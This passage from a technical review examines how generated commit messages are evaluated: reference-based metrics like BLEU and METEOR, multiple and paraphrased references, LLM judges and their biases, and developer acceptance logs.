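Coverage here is the chance that a valid correction is among the references. In one example, a phrase is wrong with probability 0.8, the program's correction is valid with probability 0.6, and coverage is 0.3. Changing the phrase is then rewarded 18% of the time and leaving it alone 20%, so a program tuned on this score would learn to leave the phrase unchanged even though it is probably wrong. If coverage rose to 0.5, correcting the phrase would be rewarded 30% of the time. A commit message generator has a similar incentive to leave out a specific reason if few references are likely to contain it.

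### Billions of references

Unlike exact matching, overlap metrics give partial credit, so a reference only has to be close to the candidate. In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) tried to provide a close reference for every valid translation of 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences.

Their annotators typed alternatives for each phrase, such as "prime minister", "premier" and "head of government", rather than whole translations, and then combined the phrases into larger ones. One annotator's alternatives typically produced millions of translations per sentence, and all the annotators' alternatives together produced more than ten billion. The HyTER score is the smallest number of word edits that turns the candidate into any of these translations, divided by the length of that translation.

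Even so, the encoded translations often did not include ones that other people had written independently. On average, reaching the nearest encoded translation meant changing 19% of the words for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of these edits were minor, such as changes to optional function words, spelling, or "this" for "that".

Dreyer and Marcu compared several metrics with how much people had to edit each machine translation to correct it. The table shows the correlations for single sentences.

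| Metric | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, 1 reference | 0.512 | 0.464 |
| BLEU, 4 references | 0.675 | 0.608 |
| HyTER, billions of references | 0.643 | 0.708 |

Using four references instead of one improved BLEU considerably in both languages. Moving from BLEU with four references to HyTER with billions helped only for Chinese, and some of that gain may come from HyTER's different formula. For Arabic texts of 64 sentences, all three correlations were between 0.96 and 0.98, so extra references made little difference once sentence-level errors had averaged out.

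Each annotator needed 2 to 2.5 hours per sentence, and Dreyer and Marcu recommend two or three annotators. If a commit took four hours, a test set of 3,000 commits would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work.

### The choice of reference can decide the ranking

With only a few references, the ranking of systems can depend on which references a dataset happens to contain. *References Matter* (2025) tested this on three collections of texts that each had several human-written summaries, repeatedly drawing references at random and ranking the same summarisation systems against each draw. With one reference per text, the rankings from BLEU and ROUGE agreed only weakly to moderately between draws, and some pairs of rankings correlated negatively. Metrics that compare meaning gave more stable rankings.

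The researchers also scored each human summary against the other human summaries of the same text. The average ROUGE-L score was 25 to 29 out of 100 in all three collections. On newer texts covering 12 genres, correlations with human ratings tended to rise with the number of references, but they were weak or absent overall.

More references would make such rankings steadier, but the rankings can still be wrong if the reference writers share a habit. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) studied one such habit in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*. Translators tend to follow the word order and sentence structure of the source, so ordinary references favour systems that do the same and penalise those that write more natural sentences.

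They took 22 English-to-German systems from a 2019 competition and commissioned a second translation of the test set. They also asked linguists to paraphrase both translations as much as possible without changing the meaning, after a trial with milder instructions had produced only small changes. The table gives the Kendall correlation between BLEU and human ratings of the systems.

| References | Correlation |
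|---|---|
| Original translation | 0.72 |
| Second translation | 0.76 |
| Both translations | 0.75 |
| Paraphrase of the original | 0.79 |
| Both paraphrases | 0.79 |
| All four | 0.75 |

With 22 systems there are 231 pairs, so the rise from 0.72 to 0.79 means BLEU orders about eight more pairs correctly. Using two references of the same kind did no better than using the better one alone. All four references together did no better than the two ordinary translations, because a paraphrase shares few n-grams with any system's output and the ordinary translations supply nearly all the matches.

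Paraphrasing the reference mattered more among the best systems. Human raters ranked Facebook's system first, but its BLEU of 43.6 against the original translation placed it sixth among the raters' top seven. Against the paraphrase, its score fell to 15.1 but was the highest of the seven, and the other six followed in the raters' order apart from ties. Some of these scores differ by only a few tenths of a point, so part of the agreement may be luck, but paraphrases of the 2018 test set also improved the correlations with human ratings.

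Paraphrased references also changed which sequences matched. The four-token sequence in Facebook's output that most often matched the ordinary references was the German for ", he said." The most common matches with the paraphrases were sequences that carry content, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia". This suggests that a second reference for a commit message would add little if it came from a developer who also starts every message with "Fix".

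Raters judged the paraphrases slightly less accurate than the translations they came from (81.8 against 85.3 out of 100), so the most accurate reference isn't always the best one for scoring. Still, *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (2024) recommends avoiding low-quality references and balancing the quality of the rest against their number.

### References written by a language model

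Paraphrasing with a language model is much cheaper than hiring a linguist. *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite each reference in ten ways, with instructions such as changing the sentence structure, tone or level of formality. It then scored each candidate against all 11 references and kept the best score. The table shows how this changed the Kendall correlation between metric scores and human ratings of single sentences, for Chinese-to-English translations from a 2022 competition.

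| Metric | 1 reference | 11 references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.145 | 0.194 |
| chrF | 0.147 | 0.191 |
| BERTScore | 0.316 | 0.342 |
| COMET | 0.356 | 0.368 |

BLEU and chrF gained most from extra references, because they credit a paraphrase only when its wording overlaps with a reference. But changing the metric helped more than adding references; BLEU with 11 references still did much worse than BERTScore with one.

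When Tang and colleagues averaged the scores over the references instead of keeping the best one, the average correlation across six metrics fell below its level with a single reference. Averaging lowers the score of a candidate that matches one reference perfectly but differs from the others. For neural metrics, the benefit of adding references levelled off, and Tang and colleagues suggest that using more than 20 may not be worthwhile.

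All ten instructions were meant to keep the original meaning, so this method can't produce a reference that makes a different point. It therefore doesn't address the most common reason METEOR gave good commit messages low scores. Tang and colleagues also warn that rewriting technical terms may cause errors in specialised fields. In a commit message, replacing a method name with a synonym would make the reference wrong.

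References written by a model could also favour models that write like it. The 2022 competition was held before ChatGPT was released, so the experiment could hardly have revealed an advantage for systems that write like GPT-3.5. *References Matter* cautions that language models write less varied texts than people do, and that replacing human references with theirs might introduce bias. This risk is worth taking seriously because of the reversal Imani and colleagues found when GPT-4's commit messages replaced the developers' as references.

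Another risk is that a model saw a public test set's references during training and can reproduce them. *Towards Multiple References Era* (2023) reports that using several references greatly reduces the resulting errors in n-gram metrics but not in neural ones.

### Better references for commit messages

None of these experiments used commit messages. The closest evidence is the earlier comparison by Zeng and colleagues, which used a single reference per commit. When they kept only the 236 commits with well-rated references, METEOR's correlation with the What ratings rose from 0.42 to 0.53, but BLEU's rose only from 0.08 to 0.09.

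METEOR's improvement probably came from the references, not from the remaining commits being easier to judge. Zeng and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the messages from the diff without a reference, and its correlation rose only from 0.65 to 0.67. BLEU probably gained little because most messages still scored zero.

Filtering helped less for Why, where the correlation for sentence embeddings fell slightly, from 0.18 to 0.16. Filtering also takes a lot of human work, because people have to rate every reference first. They could rate the generated messages instead, although rated references can be reused for later generators.

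Tsvetkov and colleagues at JetBrains proposed getting several good references from people's edits to generated messages. Each message can be scored against the edited versions of other messages for the same commit, as well as against the developer's original. They argue that the edited messages may be better references than the originals because somebody has checked them.

The method avoids scoring a message against its own edited version, which would resemble it. But if the same model wrote all the drafts, the edited versions of the other drafts will still contain some of its phrasing, which would put a new generator with a different style at a disadvantage. JetBrains users saved most generated messages unchanged, so without filtering, most references collected from them would be the old model's text.

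The study doesn't show whether such references improve the usual metrics, because Tsvetkov and colleagues didn't compare the results with those from the original references alone. They also had to use recruited editors and synthetic data instead of real users' edits.

The recruited editors also had to explain changes in projects that were not their own. The reason for a change is hard to find without knowing the code, so the web application showed them a language model's summary of the project and an extended description of the change. Any outsider who writes additional references has the same problem. They can describe What changed from the diff alone, but to explain Why they need the original developer, a bug report, or a model's guess.

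## Can messages be judged without a reference?

Yes, a person or a language model can read a message next to its diff and rate how well it describes and explains the change. These ratings agree with people's ratings much better than similarity scores do. Any valid message can score well because it isn't compared with one developer's wording. But a rater who has only the diff often can't tell whether the stated reason for a change is the real one, and language models also have biases.

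### Rating by people

Human raters usually score several qualities separately. Zeng and colleagues used only two, What and Why. Xiong and colleagues used five: how fully the message covers the change, and whether it gives a sound reason, explains the effect on the software, is concise, and is fluent and clear (often called expressiveness).

Expressiveness no longer separates generators well. In Xiong and colleagues' evaluation, eight setups with the same language model scored 3.68 to 3.75 out of 4 on expressiveness, but 2.30 to 3.05 on giving a sound reason. Zeng and colleagues did not rate conciseness or expressiveness, partly because even an older generator, RACE, had averaged above 4.8 out of 5 on each.

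Their six raters, all with more than five years of development experience, first scored the same 50 messages from 0 to 4 and discussed their differences. Then each rated the other 750 messages alone, with access to the project's repository. The work took about six days. The Spearman correlation between two raters was typically about 0.67 for What and 0.70 for Why, so even trained developers with a shared scale often ranked messages differently.

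Xiong and colleagues report similar agreement among their three raters, from 0.61 to 0.66 depending on which quality was rated. They calculated it after the raters had discussed their larger disagreements, so the raters' independent agreement was probably lower.

### How a language model becomes a judge

An LLM judge gets much the same instructions as a human rater. In outline, the fullest prompt that Zeng and colleagues tested contains:

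```
Role:      an experienced software engineer
Criteria:  What = how accurately the message captures the change
           Why  = how well it explains the reason for the change
Scale:     0 (poor) to 4 (excellent)
Examples:  messages of high and low quality
Input:     the diff and the message to score
Task:      evaluate step by step, then score both criteria
```

The examples show the model what good and bad messages look like. The instruction to work step by step makes the model write an analysis before it gives scores, so the analysis can influence the scores. Language models choose their words partly at random, so Zeng and colleagues ran each evaluation three times and averaged the scores.

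GPT-4 did best of the four models tried. The table gives the Spearman correlations between its scores and the average human rating of 400 messages written by developers.

| Prompt | What | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria only | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| With examples | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| With both | 0.65 | 0.78 |

Reasoning helped a lot with scoring the Why criterion but did not help with What. Scoring both criteria in one prompt also worked better for Why than using separate prompts.

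Zeng and colleagues then used the last prompt on 400 generated messages. With it, GPT-4 again reached 0.65 for What and 0.78 for Why, whereas METEOR, the best reference-based metric, reached 0.42 and 0.20. METEOR had put 102 messages at the opposite end of the scale from the raters, but GPT-4 put none there under the same thresholds.

### Is the judge as good as a person?

Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 rates commit messages about as well as a person, because its correlations are close to those between two raters. But they compared GPT-4 with the average of six raters, which gives it the same advantage that METEOR had in Hu and colleagues' study. If any two raters correlate at r, another equally good rater should correlate with the average of n raters at:

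```
r × √n / √(1 + (n − 1) × r)
```

With six raters, this gives about 0.79 for What and 0.81 for Why. GPT-4's 0.78 for Why is close to what one more developer would achieve, but its 0.65 for What is clearly lower. GPT-4 had only the diff, while the raters could also look at the repository. The model dates from June 2023, so a current one might do better.

Two features of the generated messages could have made the judge look better than it is. Zeng and colleagues told the models to write a fifth of them badly, and bad messages are easy to recognise. This probably matters little, since the correlations were the same for the developers' messages, which nobody had deliberately made worse. But GPT-4 also wrote about a third of the generated messages, so it was partly grading its own work.

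To check for such bias, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the developers' messages, and two of the researchers kept the 342 whose meaning had not changed. GPT-4 scored its own versions 0.08 points higher than the originals on both What and Why. Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 also scored GPT-4's wording slightly higher, so the preference may be for the style of language models in general. The researchers also took 25 pairs, each with a developer's message and a generated one that humans had rated equally for What. On What, GPT-4 gave the generated messages 3.72 on average and the developers' messages 3.40. It showed no such gap for Why, and 25 pairs are too few for a firm conclusion.

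The judge, GPT-4, also did not always give the same message the same score. Two scores for the same message were identical about three quarters of the time, and they differed by more than one point in 3% of comparisons for What and 8% for Why. Rewording a message changed its score by about a third of a point on average, whereas it can lower a BLEU score from 100 to 0.

Zeng and colleagues therefore warn against reading anything into a small gap, such as an average of 3.78 for one generator and 3.71 for another. Random variation is a weak reason for this warning, because a standard deviation of 0.24 per message shrinks to about 0.01 in an average over 400 messages. Averaging does not reduce the preference for a language model's wording, which at 0.08 points is larger than the 0.07-point gap in this example.

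Scores from different judges aren't comparable. For the same developer-written messages, the average Why score was 1.16 with QwQ as the judge and 2.35 with Qwen2.5.

### When every language model passes

Wan and colleagues replaced the rating scale with five yes-or-no criteria for their CommitSuite dataset. On a scale, a message that fully covers a complex change tends to lose points for conciseness, so they ask instead whether the message contains anything useless. Their judge, DeepSeek-V3, gets the diff, the message and any related bug reports or discussions. The table gives the range of pass rates for four older generators and six language models on 1,000 commits, and the pass rates for a separate random sample of 1,000 developers' messages.

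| Criterion | What a message needs to pass | Older generators | Language models | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality | A reason for the change | 1–2% | 92–97% | 34% |
| Comprehensiveness | A summary that covers all affected files | 8–28% | 100% | 48% |
| Non-redundancy | No repeated or useless content | 54–91% | 97–99% | 49% |
| Authenticity | No changes that the code doesn't contain | 24–76% | 99–100% | 50% |
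| Logicality | Reasonable and logical content | 2–63% | 100% | 49% |

The test separates the older generators from the language models but barely distinguishes among the six language models. The largest gap among them is on rationality, where DeepSeek-V3 scores 92% and GPT-4.1 scores 97%. On each of the other four criteria, all six are within two percentage points of each other. DeepSeek-V3 was also the judge, and its lower rationality score gives no sign that it favoured its own messages.

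To validate the judge, Wan and colleagues had three developers apply the criteria to 300 messages and settle their disagreements in a discussion. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

The judge's kappa with the final human verdicts was 0.849, while the average kappa between two developers was 0.817. As with the correlations in the GPT-4 study, the judge is compared with the group's verdict and the developers with one another, so the higher kappa doesn't show that the judge is better than a person.

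The 300 messages also came from both the older generators and the language models. Many verdicts were therefore easy, since a message copied from another commit is usually plainly wrong. Kappa for the language models' messages alone could be much lower. If a person and the judge each passed 97% of those messages and agreed on 96%, chance agreement would be 0.97² + 0.03², or about 94%, and kappa would be only 0.31. Both would fail the same message in only 1% of cases, although each would fail 3%. Wan and colleagues don't report a separate kappa for the language models.

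Non-redundancy is the least reliable criterion. The developers failed about 15% of the messages that the judge passed on it, many times more than the two-point spread between the language models. The judge also tended to pass empty stock phrases such as "Merge pull request ...".

The language models' messages do differ in quality, and a finer scale can detect the differences. Xiong and colleagues compared their system, CAMGen, with OMEGA, an earlier system that also gives a language model information about the surrounding code, using the same model for both. Three raters scored the messages for 50 commits on a scale from 0 to 4. CAMGen averaged 3.34 for coverage and OMEGA 3.15 (95% confidence interval for the difference: 0.11 to 0.29). The raters had also seen the developer's message, but their scores still separated two systems that would probably both pass nearly every yes-or-no check.

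### Reasons and conventions outside the diff

Suppose a commit raises a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds. One generated message gives the reason as "because large uploads were failing", and another as "to match the new server's limit". Only one of these can be the developer's reason, but a judge given only the diff cannot tell which. A third message, "Raise time limit to 60 seconds", gives no reason and gets a lower Why score than either.

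A diff-only judge therefore rewards guessing. Suppose a generator always guesses the reason for a commit, its guesses are right 40% of the time, and every plausible reason earns 3 points out of 4. It averages 3 for Why while misleading readers on 60% of commits. A generator that leaves the reason out when it doesn't have one scores close to 0.

GPT-4's high correlation with human ratings for Why doesn't rule out that it accepts plausible but wrong reasons. Human raters who had to work out the reason from the code would also accept a plausible guess, so the judge and the raters could agree and both be wrong. The authenticity criterion in CommitSuite doesn't address this problem because it covers invented code changes, not invented reasons. The bug reports that Wan and colleagues give their judge help only for commits that have one.

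Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Commit Message Generation using LLMs via In-Context Learning*, give some idea of how often the diff is not enough. They read 200 model-written messages that had scored zero on every overlap metric and considered 58.5% of them correct. Another 10.5% were wrong because the diff lacked information that the model needed, such as a related bug report, and a judge that sees only the diff would lack it too.

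A judge can also miss project conventions. Tsvetkov and colleagues describe a user who rewrites a generated message to fit the Conventional Commits format. The rewrite may not change the content, but only the rewritten message is acceptable in that project. A general prompt gives the judge no basis for scoring the two versions differently. Researchers can add a project's rules to the prompt, but only those the project has written down.

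### Length, own style and a supplied reference

Other researchers have found that LLM judges often favour long answers. Robinson and Kummerfeld tested judges of code summaries for this bias and found almost no correlation between score and length in most cases. Their summaries are one-line descriptions, so this is limited reassurance about commit messages, which language models often stretch to several sentences.

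A judge is also least reliable when rating the quality on which padded messages should score poorly. Wu and colleagues had three people and GPT-4 rate 400 messages from 1 to 5. The table gives the Spearman correlations with the human ratings.

| Quality | GPT-4 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Expressiveness | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Conciseness | 0.32 | 0.26 |

GPT-4 hardly improved on METEOR for conciseness. People rated most of the messages as fairly concise, which leaves less variation for any metric to match. But when Robinson and Kummerfeld asked a language model judge about accuracy, adequacy and conciseness in separate prompts, the scores hardly changed, and all three prompts mainly measured adequacy. When asked about conciseness, the judge sometimes criticized a summary as incorrect or not specific enough. A low "conciseness" score from a language model may have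 little to do with length.

The evidence on whether judges favour their own output is mixed. Robinson and Kummerfeld's Claude judge gave the top rating to 92.7% of the code summaries that Claude wrote. Nobody rated those summaries by hand, so they may have deserved it. Their GPT-4o judge ranked the systems built on GPT-4 last.

Deutsch and colleagues (2022), cited by Robinson and Kummerfeld, give a more basic reason to expect some bias. They argue that a reference-free metric in effect creates its own reference, so its accuracy is limited by how well it could do the task itself. If that is right, an LLM judge replaces one developer's choice of content with one model's. The judge can still accept several valid messages, which a count of matching words can't, but it may undervalue a point that the model would not have made.

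Researchers can also give the judge the human-written reference, but the judge may then just measure similarity to it. Robinson and Kummerfeld tested judging with and without the reference on code summaries. The Claude judge's scores correlated with people's overall ratings at 0.47 with the reference and 0.46 without it, a difference easily explained by chance. The correlation for METEOR, the best overlap metric in that test, was 0.31.

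The reference had a larger effect on ratings of particular qualities, though not always in the same direction. Removing it raised the judge's correlation with accuracy from 0.62 to 0.69 in one dataset, but lowered the correlation with adequacy from 0.61 to 0.55 in another. Robinson and Kummerfeld did not test these differences for significance. They found that similarity metrics did much worse when the reference was poor, while the judges, which also had the code, did not. Since many developers' commit messages are unreliable references, judging without one seems the safer default.

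### Judges of other software text

The success with commit messages may not extend to harder material. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight language models judge whether 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions were correct. Even the best model often misjudged both the correctness of code and the quality of code summaries.

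*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier test in which Llama 2 agreed moderately with experts when judging simple software requirements and poorly when judging complex ones. If commit messages follow the same pattern, LLM judges will be weakest on large changes, where a good message is most useful.

There is still little direct evidence on commit messages. The literature review *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) lists only one study of them, which grades how well a message explains what changed and why.

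### What users accept and edit

Software companies can also judge generated messages by what users do with them. JetBrains logs how many characters users of its Python editor change before they save a generated message. During one month in the spring of 2024, users saved 78% of the messages unedited, which looks like strong approval.

Tsvetkov and colleagues also report that these unedited messages came from only 33% of the users. The other 22% of messages came from the remaining 67%. If the two groups don't overlap, as the percentages suggest, users who made no changes saved about seven times as many messages on average as users who edited theirs. A minority of heavy users can therefore account for most of a high acceptance rate, even when most users edit their messages.

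Tsvetkov and colleagues offer two explanations. The messages may have been good enough, or the users may not have cared enough about commit messages to check them. The log doesn't show which is right, because JetBrains does not store the messages. The users had also signed up to test early versions of the software, so they may not be typical developers.

Still, these users have an advantage over all other raters, because they made the change and know why. An author who reads "because large uploads were failing" can tell at once whether it is true. Authors' corrections to the stated reason are the best available evidence about the Why, but a count of changed characters mixes them with cuts and changes of style. The author is also a poor judge of whether someone else will understand the message in two years.

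### Which methods cover each other's gaps

| Method | What it measures | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the developer's message | Agreement with one author's content and wording | Marks down other valid messages |
| Human rating against the diff | What careful readers think of the content | Slow, and often can't confirm the reason |
| LLM judge | An approximation of those ratings | Favours language models' style and is weak on conciseness |
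| Acceptance and editing | What the author was willing to save | Can't separate approval from indifference |

Robinson and Kummerfeld recommend using an LLM judge together with an embedding-based similarity metric during development, and human raters for the final evaluation. The judge and the metric complement each other because they have different biases: the judge can favor its own writing, while the metric depends on the reference. If a new version of a generator scores higher on both, neither bias is likely to explain the gain. If the two disagree, somebody has to read the messages. Adding the similarity metric costs almost nothing, since in their tests a Claude verdict cost about $0.024, some 12,000 times as much as a comparison by embeddings.

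An LLM judge also costs less than human raters. Zeng and colleagues estimate $0.08 per GPT-4 evaluation, or about $64 for the 800 messages that took their raters six days. The time saved is best spent on checking the judge against human ratings. A sample of 100 messages is useful for this if they all come from the systems under comparison, because including much weaker systems will make the judge look more reliable than it is. Raters should score the messages on a scale or choose the better of two, since nearly all the messages would pass a yes-or-no check.

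An LLM judge and a human rater who see only the diff can agree on a false reason for a change, because the real reason may not be in the diff. A similarity metric can detect the error only if the developer's own message gives the real reason. To check the reason a message gives, researchers need to consult the bug report or ask the author. A tool that already asks developers to approve a generated message could also ask whether its stated reason is correct. Answering would take seconds, and the answer would be more informative than the number of characters the developer changed.
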